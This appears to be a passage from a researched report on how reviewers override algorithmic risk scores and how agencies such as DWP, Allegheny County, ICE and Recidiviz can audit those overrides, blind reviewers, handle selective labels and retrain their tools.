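Doctors override most of these alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reviewed one hospital's records and found that doctors overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) cites a study of two large academic medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013. The 2018 paper attributes high override rates to alerts that aren't specific enough,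 and also describes "alert fatigue", in which doctors respond less and less to a kind of alert they see repeatedly.

These figures don't prove that doctors click without thinking, because overriding a useless alert is the right thing to do. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) checked 382 alerts against patients' medical records and found that only 28 (7.3 per cent) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure is probably lower than it would be for all alerts.

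In the same sample, doctors let 182 alerts stand. Even if these included all 28 relevant alerts, the other 154 (about 85 per cent) had no clinical importance. Neither overriding an alert nor letting it stand is therefore good evidence that the doctor thought carefully about it.

Habit doesn't explain everything, however. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where doctors overrode 57 per cent of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69 per cent for the least ill. Residents (doctors still in training) overrode 64 per cent and senior faculty 56 per cent. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Doctors clicking automatically would have had no reason to vary their answers with the patient's condition.

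Most of this evidence concerns whether overrides were justified, not whether the recorded reasons were true. Both Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, and Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, treat these as separate questions. A doctor may be right to prescribe a drug and still choose "will monitor patient" only because it is the first option on the list. To test that reason, a hospital would have to look for the blood tests or follow-up visits that monitoring involves. A child protection agency could test "services already in place" by checking whether a service had an open case for the family on the day the reason was recorded.

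Medication alerts are only partly comparable to risk scores. An alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, so overriding it is usually the quickest way to carry on. When a risk score form requires reasons only for disagreement, agreeing is quicker. If tired workers habitually choose whichever answer takes less effort, doctors could override nearly every alert while probation staff accept nearly every score.

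### Who has to explain

An agency can reduce the pull towards agreeing with the score by asking case managers for a reason whether they agree or disagree, but it has to choose between treating both answers equally and getting a detailed record of disagreement. Suppose case managers review 1,000 scores, disagree with 50 of them, and take three minutes to write each reason. Explaining only the disagreements would take two and a half hours, while explaining every judgement would take 50 hours.

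| Who must give a reason | Reasons for disagreeing | Reasons for agreeing | Total writing time | Average writing time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who disagrees | 50 | 0 | 2.5 hours | Agree: none. Disagree: 3 minutes |
| Everyone who disagrees and one in ten who agree | 50 | 95 | 7.25 hours | Agree: 18 seconds. Disagree: 3 minutes |
| One in ten, whatever the answer | 5 | 95 | 5 hours | 18 seconds either way |
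| Everyone | 50 | 950 | 50 hours | 3 minutes either way |

The second rule produces a useful sample of agreements, but disagreeing still takes ten times as much writing on average. The third makes the two answers equally easy and takes less time, but the agency learns why workers disagreed in only five cases. The agency could let workers volunteer a reason whenever they want to report an obvious fault, such as the software merging two people's records.

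The timing of the request matters too. If workers know in advance that a case is in the sample, they will probably take more care over it, and the agency will overestimate the care they take over the rest. If the request appears only after they have answered, any case might need an explanation, which is closer to the conditions in Skitka and colleagues' experiment. But workers may then invent a justification for an answer they gave without thinking. These arguments are based on incentives, and none of the field studies or laboratory experiments above compared the four rules.

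### Reviewers who don't know the score

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) avoids the problem in one system by not showing the reviewer the model's output. New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they can't wait for their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or declines them.

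According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its published description of the tool, the employee receives no risk rating and doesn't know that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a randomly selected control group. This is blinded review, in which the employee judges a case without knowing the score or why the case was chosen.

Blinding makes it possible to measure the model fairly. Suppose the model were useless, so that fraud was equally common among flagged and random requests, and blinded reviewers declined 2 in 100 of each. Reviewers who knew which requests the model had flagged might look harder at those and decline 6 in 100, which would make the model seem three times as good as random selection. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective as the random sample, and as long as the blinding works, suspicion of flagged requests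 can't explain the difference.

The blinding could fail without anyone noticing. If control cases make up only a small share of referrals, an experienced employee can safely assume that the next one is high-risk. DWP withholds the number of referrals, so outsiders can't judge how likely this is. Employees may also learn which kinds of request keep arriving.

Even reviewers who can't see the model's rating can make wrong decisions. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), counts a referral as correct if the employee declined the request, so wrongly declining an honest claimant improves the model's measured performance. The employee reviews "all available and relevant information", so a prejudice about, say, the claimant's nationality could still affect the decision if the rating were hidden.

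Employees made their decisions without seeing the model's risk label, which helped reveal a weakness in the model. It was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but employees declined the flagged requests of both groups at similar rates. The model also flagged people in some age groups more often than 35 to 44-year-olds, but employees were less likely to decline the flagged requests from those groups. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for these groups and said it would retrain the model. If employees had seen a high-risk label on each flagged request, they might have declined more of them and hidden the problem.

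DWP told MPs in December 2025 that over three years its agents had rejected about 7,000 of the requests that the model identified as high-risk, directly saving less than £5 million. It said its wider improvements in fraud control had prevented much larger losses. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported in April that the technology was still in use despite criticism. None of these figures shows whether agents make better decisions when they don't know the model's rating, because the department hasn't published a comparison with agents who do. This blinding is established practice in the field, but its effect on reviewers is still inferred.

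Little is lost by hiding a score that is used only to select cases, because the selection is finished before the reviewer opens the file. In child protection, the score is meant to inform a team about a family's history, and the Colorado trial suggests that teams use it well. A child protection agency can delay showing the score, but would lose that benefit by hiding it altogether. Reviewers who can't see a score also can't report what is wrong with it. DWP's employees can approve or decline a request, but they can't object that the model has assessed it wrongly.

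Reviewing random cases can make people wait longer for their money. Flagged requests that employees went on to approve took a median of one day longer to pay than those approved automatically, and people in the control group presumably face a similar delay despite having done nothing to prompt it. Most people can tolerate waiting a day, but it is harder for someone with no money for food. Investigating randomly chosen families for child abuse would be far harder to justify. A child protection agency could instead have a second team reread a random sample of closed reports, without knowing the scores, and contact a family only if the team found a reason to.

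### The 2026 test on Universal Credit claims

DWP is now testing AI on a much larger group. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was testing a model that chooses existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect these reviews to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

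The department says that staff will make all the decisions in the test. That does not establish whether they will know that a model chose the claim, see a rating, or also receive randomly chosen claims. The blinding used with the advances model may not apply here, because the published description covers only that model.

Parliamentary records don't settle the question either. The MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In its reply of 22 October, printed in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department gave none of these figures and said it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with a model that sends claims to a case review, where an employee checks their accuracy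 and may or may not then suspect fraud. The department did not describe what that employee sees.

Impact assessments that the department released for Targeted Case Reviews are no more helpful. *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, a discussion on Rightsnet, a forum for welfare rights advisers, is named after the only words the department left visible in one part of an assessment. The department blacked out the same part of another assessment completely. The visible words would be true whether an employee saw only the claimant's documents or saw a large red warning beside the claimant's name.

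### Cases with known answers

An agency can also test its reviewers by planting cases in their work. Airport security routinely does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that agencies using AI to detect fraud should build pilots and audits around how examiners actually use the tools. Planted cases would be one way to do this.

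The outcome of an old case can't show whether its score was wrong, so it is safer to test reviewers on scores that contain a deliberate error. The agency could take a closed case and copy the fault in Allegheny County's software, calculating the score as though a parent had no earlier reports but leaving those reports in the file. A reviewer who reads the file has a fair chance of noticing the error. The test should include as many scores that are too high as too low, since Allegheny's screeners gave little sign of noticing the high ones. It also needs some correct scores, because otherwise a reviewer who distrusts every score would get a perfect result.

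The fault in Allegheny affected real families, and no agency should deliberately cause that. Planted cases must be old or invented, and the software must stop them from triggering a visit or changing anyone's record. Staff should know that the agency uses planted cases, although they may resent the practice and start trying to spot them.

Planted cases also take time. At Douglas County's pace of 12 minutes a report, 20 of them would take a reviewer four hours. If the reviewer caught half of the faults, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, far too wide for judging one person. Thirty reviewers with 20 cases each would bring the margin for the whole office down to about four points, if their results were independent. The agency could then tell whether its reviewers usually catch this kind of fault, but would learn little about which reviewers do.

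## Can recorded disagreement be used to correct the tool?

Planted cases show an agency how its reviewers handle errors it already knows about. In live cases nobody knows which scores are wrong, but each recorded disagreement may point to an error. An agency can use these disagreements to correct data, change its rules or retrain the model. One good note from a screener may be enough to correct data, but retraining requires outcome data that the agency often doesn't have.

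### From a single fault to a new model

To find faulty inputs, an agency needs the reviewer's reason and the inputs exactly as the tool read them that day. A single case can be enough to reveal an error. If a screener notes that a father has three earlier reports and the stored inputs show none, someone can quickly check the database and then search for other families with the same error. In Allegheny County, inputs wrongly recorded as zero went unnoticed for more than two years, although screeners investigated many of the families whose scores were too low. Most of those decisions were not recorded as overrides, because a report with a middling score had no default decision to override.

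An agency needs more data to find groups of cases where overrides cluster, because it must also count the cases where reviewers left the score alone. Suppose reviewers override 60 scores for families with an open case and 40 for everyone else. If 150 families had an open case and 850 didn't, the override rates are 40 per cent and about 5 per cent. Managers should then read the reasons, since reviewers may have disputed only the indicated action and not the estimate. They should also check any cluster against later cases, because if they compare 40 groups, about two will stand out by chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

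Even a real cluster of disagreements doesn't show that the tool is wrong. US federal probation officers raised the risk levels of thousands of people convicted of sex offences, but the original levels predicted new arrests better than the raised ones.

Drift means the relationship between a tool's inputs and the outcome changes over time, for example because a county starts recording drug treatment differently. A rising override rate can be a sign of drift long before two-year outcomes are known. But override rates also rise when staff or their orders change, as they did at ICE in early 2017. The agency therefore needs a record of each override's date, the model version and any policy changes. It could also give reviewers the same small set of old cases every six months. If they judge those cases as they did before but override more live scores, the cause is probably a change in the tool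 or the families.

Changing a threshold changes how the county responds to a score without changing the score itself. Suppose a county investigates by default from a score of 18, and supervisors override 40 per cent of the defaults at 18 but only 10 per cent at 20. That is some reason to raise the cutoff to 19. Before doing so, the county would need to know what happened to the children whose reports supervisors closed. It would also need reviewers' judgements on reports scoring 16 and 17, which have no default, in case the cutoff should move down instead. Managers would also have to decide how many needless investigations they would accept to avoid missing one child in danger, because override logs can't settle that question.

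Retraining the tool requires the most data. For every case, the agency must have the inputs and an outcome that means the same thing whether or not the reviewer followed the score. Child protection agencies usually lack such an outcome because the decision in a case affects which outcomes can be observed, a problem known as selective labels.

### Sixty closed reports

Suppose a county receives 200 reports with high scores. Reviewers investigate 140 and override the score on the other 60, screening them out. Within two years, 49 of the 140 investigated children (35 per cent) go into care. Three of the 60 screened-out children also do, after somebody reports their families again. An analyst who treats staying out of care as proof that an override was sound will conclude that the reviewers were right 57 times out of 60.

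But removal normally follows an investigation, and the reviewers had just decided against one. Closing a report makes removal unlikely whether the child is safe or in danger. A careful office that closed the reports of the safer children could produce this record, and so could an office that picked 60 reports at random:

| | Careful office | Random office |
|---|---|---|
| Removals among the 140 investigated | 49 | 49 |
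| Removals among the 60 closed | 3 | 3 |
| Removals if the county had investigated the 60 | 6 | 21 |
| Removal rate if it had investigated all 200 | 27.5% | 35% |

The county can see only the first two rows, but retraining depends on the last. If the analyst counts the 57 children as safe, the removal rate comes out at 52 in 200, or 26 per cent. That is nearly right for the careful office but much too low for the random one. If the analyst leaves out the 60 closed reports, the rate is 35 per cent, which is right for the random office but too high for the careful one. To choose between these methods, the county would already have to know how good its reviewers are.

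Without further assumptions, the data give only a range. Investigations might have led to removal for none of the 57 children or for all of them, so the rate for all 200 lies between 26 and 54.5 per cent, if the three recorded removals would have happened anyway. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out what such incomplete data can establish when an algorithm competes with people who have information it lacks. To get a single figure, the paper assumes that among cases with the same recorded data, the person's choice had nothing to do with the outcome, and that every kind of case had a real chance of producing an outcome. A screener who closes a report because of something the caller said breaks the first assumption.

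*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare as one of many fields with this problem, along with medical testing, hiring, policing and credit. In credit, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Learning about the closed cases

The county could ask a second team for a blinded review of 30 of the 60 closed reports, chosen at random. In the careful office, about three of the 30 would involve a child whom an investigation would have led the county to remove, compared with ten or eleven in the random office. The second team would probably see the difference even if it missed some of these cases. The reports have to be chosen at random because a county that rereads only the cases that ended badly will learn nothing about its ordinary overrides.

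The second team should also get 30 of the investigated reports, mixed in with the others. Otherwise its members could guess that a colleague had closed every report. The mixture also lets the county compare the two teams' decisions. If the second team would investigate 20 of the 30 investigated reports but only five of the 30 that the first reviewers closed, the two teams are sorting reports in much the same way. At 12 minutes each, the 60 reports would take one team 12 hours.

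An outcome that somebody else records is a better check than agreement between two teams, because both teams can be wrong, especially if the same people trained them. The Colorado trial used hospital visits because hospitals record injuries whether or not the county opened a case. Suppose that 10 per cent of high-scoring children would be admitted to hospital with an injury within two years if nobody investigated. Sixty of these children chosen at random would have about six admissions. If the 60 whose reports the reviewers closed had only one, the reviewers had very probably picked safer children, since chance would produce one or none only about one time in 70. Three admissions would be much weaker evidence, because chance would produce three or fewer about one time in seven.

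The 140 investigated children are a poor source for the 10 per cent figure because the investigations may have protected some of them. Closed reports with similar scores from earlier years are a fairer comparison, but earlier workers chose which of those to close, so this comparison can show only whether reviewers now choose better than earlier workers did. Hospital records also miss most neglect, and the county needs legal permission to link them to its own records.

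### Training the tool on its reviewers

An agency could avoid waiting for outcomes by treating every override as a correction. If a reviewer closed a report with a score of 19, the agency would assume the score should have been low. A model trained this way predicts reviewers' decisions, including unfair ones. Suppose reviewers overlook old drug charges when parents have steady jobs but not when they are unemployed, although the charges predict removal equally well for both groups. The new model would lower the employed parents' scores. Reviewers would then override fewer scores, and managers might take this as proof that the tool had improved. ICE did much the same by hand when it changed its detention tool's scoring to match officers' decisions.

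De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, proposed a more selective approach that uses human decisions only where experts seem to agree consistently, and recorded outcomes everywhere else. They wanted to correct a weakness in Allegheny County's choice of outcome. A child can be at risk without needing to leave home, so a tool that predicts only removal may give low scores to families who need other help. Screeners' past decisions contain some information about those families but also mistakes, which is why the method does not use all of them.

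Only one screener had decided each report, so the researchers had to estimate agreement indirectly:

1. They trained a model to predict the screener's decision from the recorded data.
2. They kept the reports where the model gave one decision a probability of more than 95 per cent and the screener had made that decision.
3. They estimated how far each prediction would move if one worker's past cases counted slightly more. A report stayed in the group if this influence was spread over several workers and more than 80 per cent of it favoured the predicted decision, or if no worker had any appreciable influence.
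4. For the reports that remained, they replaced the outcome with the screener's decision. All other reports kept their recorded outcome.
5. They trained a new model on this mixture.

The third step is there because hotline workers don't receive cases at random. If one person handles nearly all the weekend calls and investigates every one, a model can predict those decisions almost perfectly, but its accuracy reflects that person's habit rather than a consensus among workers.

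The method also fills some of the gaps that selective labels leave. If screeners almost always close a certain kind of report, the county has almost no outcomes for it, and an ordinary model has to extrapolate from other kinds of report. The new method uses the screeners' shared judgement instead.

This method works only if consistent experts are usually right, and records of their decisions can't show whether they are. It can also fail when experts consistently disagree with the action rather than the risk estimate, as screeners may do for families with an open case.

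De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 reports that Allegheny County received between 2010 and 2014. They compared the investigated reports that each model scored highest, focusing on the top quarter. A model trained only on removals was the worst at identifying families who later received services or whose allegations investigators confirmed. A model trained only on screeners' decisions was much better at both but far worse at predicting removal. The mixed model predicted removal about as well as the removal model and was considerably better at identifying services and confirmed allegations. It was not trained on data about either outcome, so the screeners' decisions must have supplied useful information.

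The test covers only families the county investigated, and services and confirmed allegations both depend on what county staff decided. The researchers say their results are not a recommendation to use the method in child welfare. The racial make-up of the highest-scoring reports hardly differed between the two models. Of the top quarter of reports, 50.0 per cent involved a Black child under the mixed model and 48.8 per cent under the removal model.

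They also ran simulations with emergency department data, using simulated experts and a known right answer for every patient. The figures below are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate about most patients, guessing about the rest | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.82 |
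| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The method still worked when experts were seriously prejudiced, as long as some decisions went against the prejudice, because the 95 per cent rule then excluded the affected cases. When every expert shared an absolute prejudice, it was treated as expertise. The researchers suggest checking whether the new model selects very different shares of each group than the old one did. A large shift would be a warning but not proof, since the old model may have been the unfair one.

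The method has two further limits for an agency that wants to apply it to an override log. First, it uses only decisions that the recorded data can predict, so it leaves out most of what screeners learn from a phone call. Second, the Allegheny screeners made their decisions before the county had a tool. Screeners who now agree with one another may do so because they all saw the same score, and the method would then feed the tool's own influence back into it as expert opinion. An agency should therefore use judgements that reviewers recorded before seeing the score.

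### Ten answers to the same gap

Later work gives reason to doubt that any method of filling in missing outcomes can be checked properly. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, so nobody can know whether those patients would have recovered. The researchers had an unusually good second review, in which small groups from a panel of 38 leading specialists went through the files. Three experts gave independent estimates for 1,428 patients.

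The researchers trained models using ten ways of handling the unknown outcomes. One method ignored those patients, another assumed that the doctors had always been right, and others used the panel's average, its most hopeful member or only the cases where its members agreed. The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with average AUCs between 0.92 and 0.93, but their predictions for the others differed widely. Doctors often consider withdrawing treatment when the chance of recovery is below 1 per cent. Depending on the model, between 0.6 and 52 per cent of the 1,650 patients fell at or below that threshold.

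Relying on expert agreement didn't remove the problem. When the researchers used the panel's agreement in both directions, the model put 10.9 per cent of these patients at or below the 1 per cent line. When they used only its agreement that a patient had almost no chance, the figure was 43.9 per cent. Part of the spread comes from the researchers' debatable choice to convert each expert's answer to the top of its range, so that "5 to 10 per cent" became 10, which makes the panel look more hopeful than it was. But that choice can't explain the differences among the models that didn't use the panel, whose figures ranged from 23.4 to 52 per cent.

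For a child protection agency, this means a retrained tool could match the old one on investigated families but give very different scores to families like those whose reports the agency closed without investigating. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend predicting a different outcome that is useful for the decision and that the agency can observe for everyone. Hospital treatment for injuries comes closer to this than removal does, despite its gaps.

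### When past decisions return as inputs

Reviewers' decisions can also affect a score without any retraining. From February 2019, ICE used a tool called the Hurricane Score for people it monitors in the community while their immigration cases are pending. According to *Hurricane Score*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 AI inventory, an officer or analyst entered what ICE already knew about a person, and a model trained on closed cases returned a score from 1 to 5, with 5 for the highest estimated risk of absconding. Officers could consider the score, among other factors, when deciding whether to tighten or relax the monitoring.

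Parvini, Burke and Bedayn (2024), in *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*, obtained an official letter that named three of the inputs: the number of violations, the time spent in the programme and whether the person had a travel document. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, says the model also used the level of monitoring already imposed. Mackler says this made people under stricter supervision more likely to get a high score, which could justify even stricter supervision. Neither the letter, as reported, nor the inventory confirms that the level of monitoring was an input, but the inventory lists "case management details", which could include it.

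If the account is right, an officer's hunch could later be mistaken for evidence. Suppose an officer has a vague doubt about someone and orders an ankle tag. At the next review, the tag raises the person's score from 3 to 4, and a second officer treats the 4 as independent support for keeping the tag. A log would show that the second officer agreed with the tool, although the score rose because of the first officer's doubt.

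The number of violations could have a similar effect. If two people each miss 2 per cent of their appointments, the one who must report monthly will miss about one every four years, while the one who must report weekly will miss about one a year. The second person will soon have a worse record, even though both are equally reliable.

The loop can also lead to looser monitoring. If ankle tags prevent people from absconding, the old cases will show less absconding among people who wore them, and the model may give such people lower scores. Either way, the score mixes the person's own risk with the effect of what ICE has already done. ICE could have reduced the problem by leaving the level of monitoring out of the model and counting missed appointments as a share of those due. Checking the result would have required complete outcome data, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that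 ICE left out some relevant participants when it calculated absconding rates.

The inventory offers little sign that disagreement could have exposed such a loop. The only user feedback it lists is "direct usability testing", which can show whether officers understand the screen but not whether a particular score was wrong. On appeals, the department selected the option saying that law, operational limits or government guidance rules out an individual appeal. A person whose file contained somebody else's violation therefore had no formal way to challenge the score. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported in July that the department now lists the tool as retired.

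### Structured feedback in Recidiviz's pilots

Some organisations collect feedback from case managers much more systematically. Recidiviz, an American nonprofit, builds software for prisons, probation and parole. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, sets out the four phases through which it introduces a program that transcribes and summarises officers' meetings with the people they supervise:

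| Phase | Officers and case managers | Their feedback | Recidiviz's checks | Meetings a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | Structured | People read every output | Up to 20 |
| 2 | Up to 5 | Structured | People read every output, and a second AI system also checks them | Up to 50 |
| 3 | Up to 10 | Less formal | People read 10%, including everything flagged | Up to 200 |
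| 4 | Up to 20 | Informal | People read a sample, and the second AI system checks everything | No limit |

Reviewers grade errors by their possible consequences. Errors that could lead to the wrong official response get the worst grade. An example is a note saying that a client uses drugs when the client said they don't. The program moves to the next phase only if error rates are low enough, and it returns to an earlier phase if there is a sustained rise. Inagaki doesn't report the permitted rates or the results, so outsiders can't tell how well the system works.

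These pilots cover transcripts, case notes and draft plans, and the article doesn't mention risk scores. The method wouldn't transfer easily to scores, because a reviewer can find errors in a transcript within minutes by comparing it with what the client said, but no similar check exists for a risk score of 4. An agency could still use staged pilots to test a score's inputs, which reviewers can compare with the file.

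It could also copy Recidiviz's practice of having people read some of the outputs that the automated check has passed. For a risk score, that means also checking the inputs in a random sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed. The checker should go back to the original source where possible. If a summary wrongly says that a client uses drugs, an officer may copy the mistake into a risk assessment, and comparing the assessment with the summary won't reveal it.
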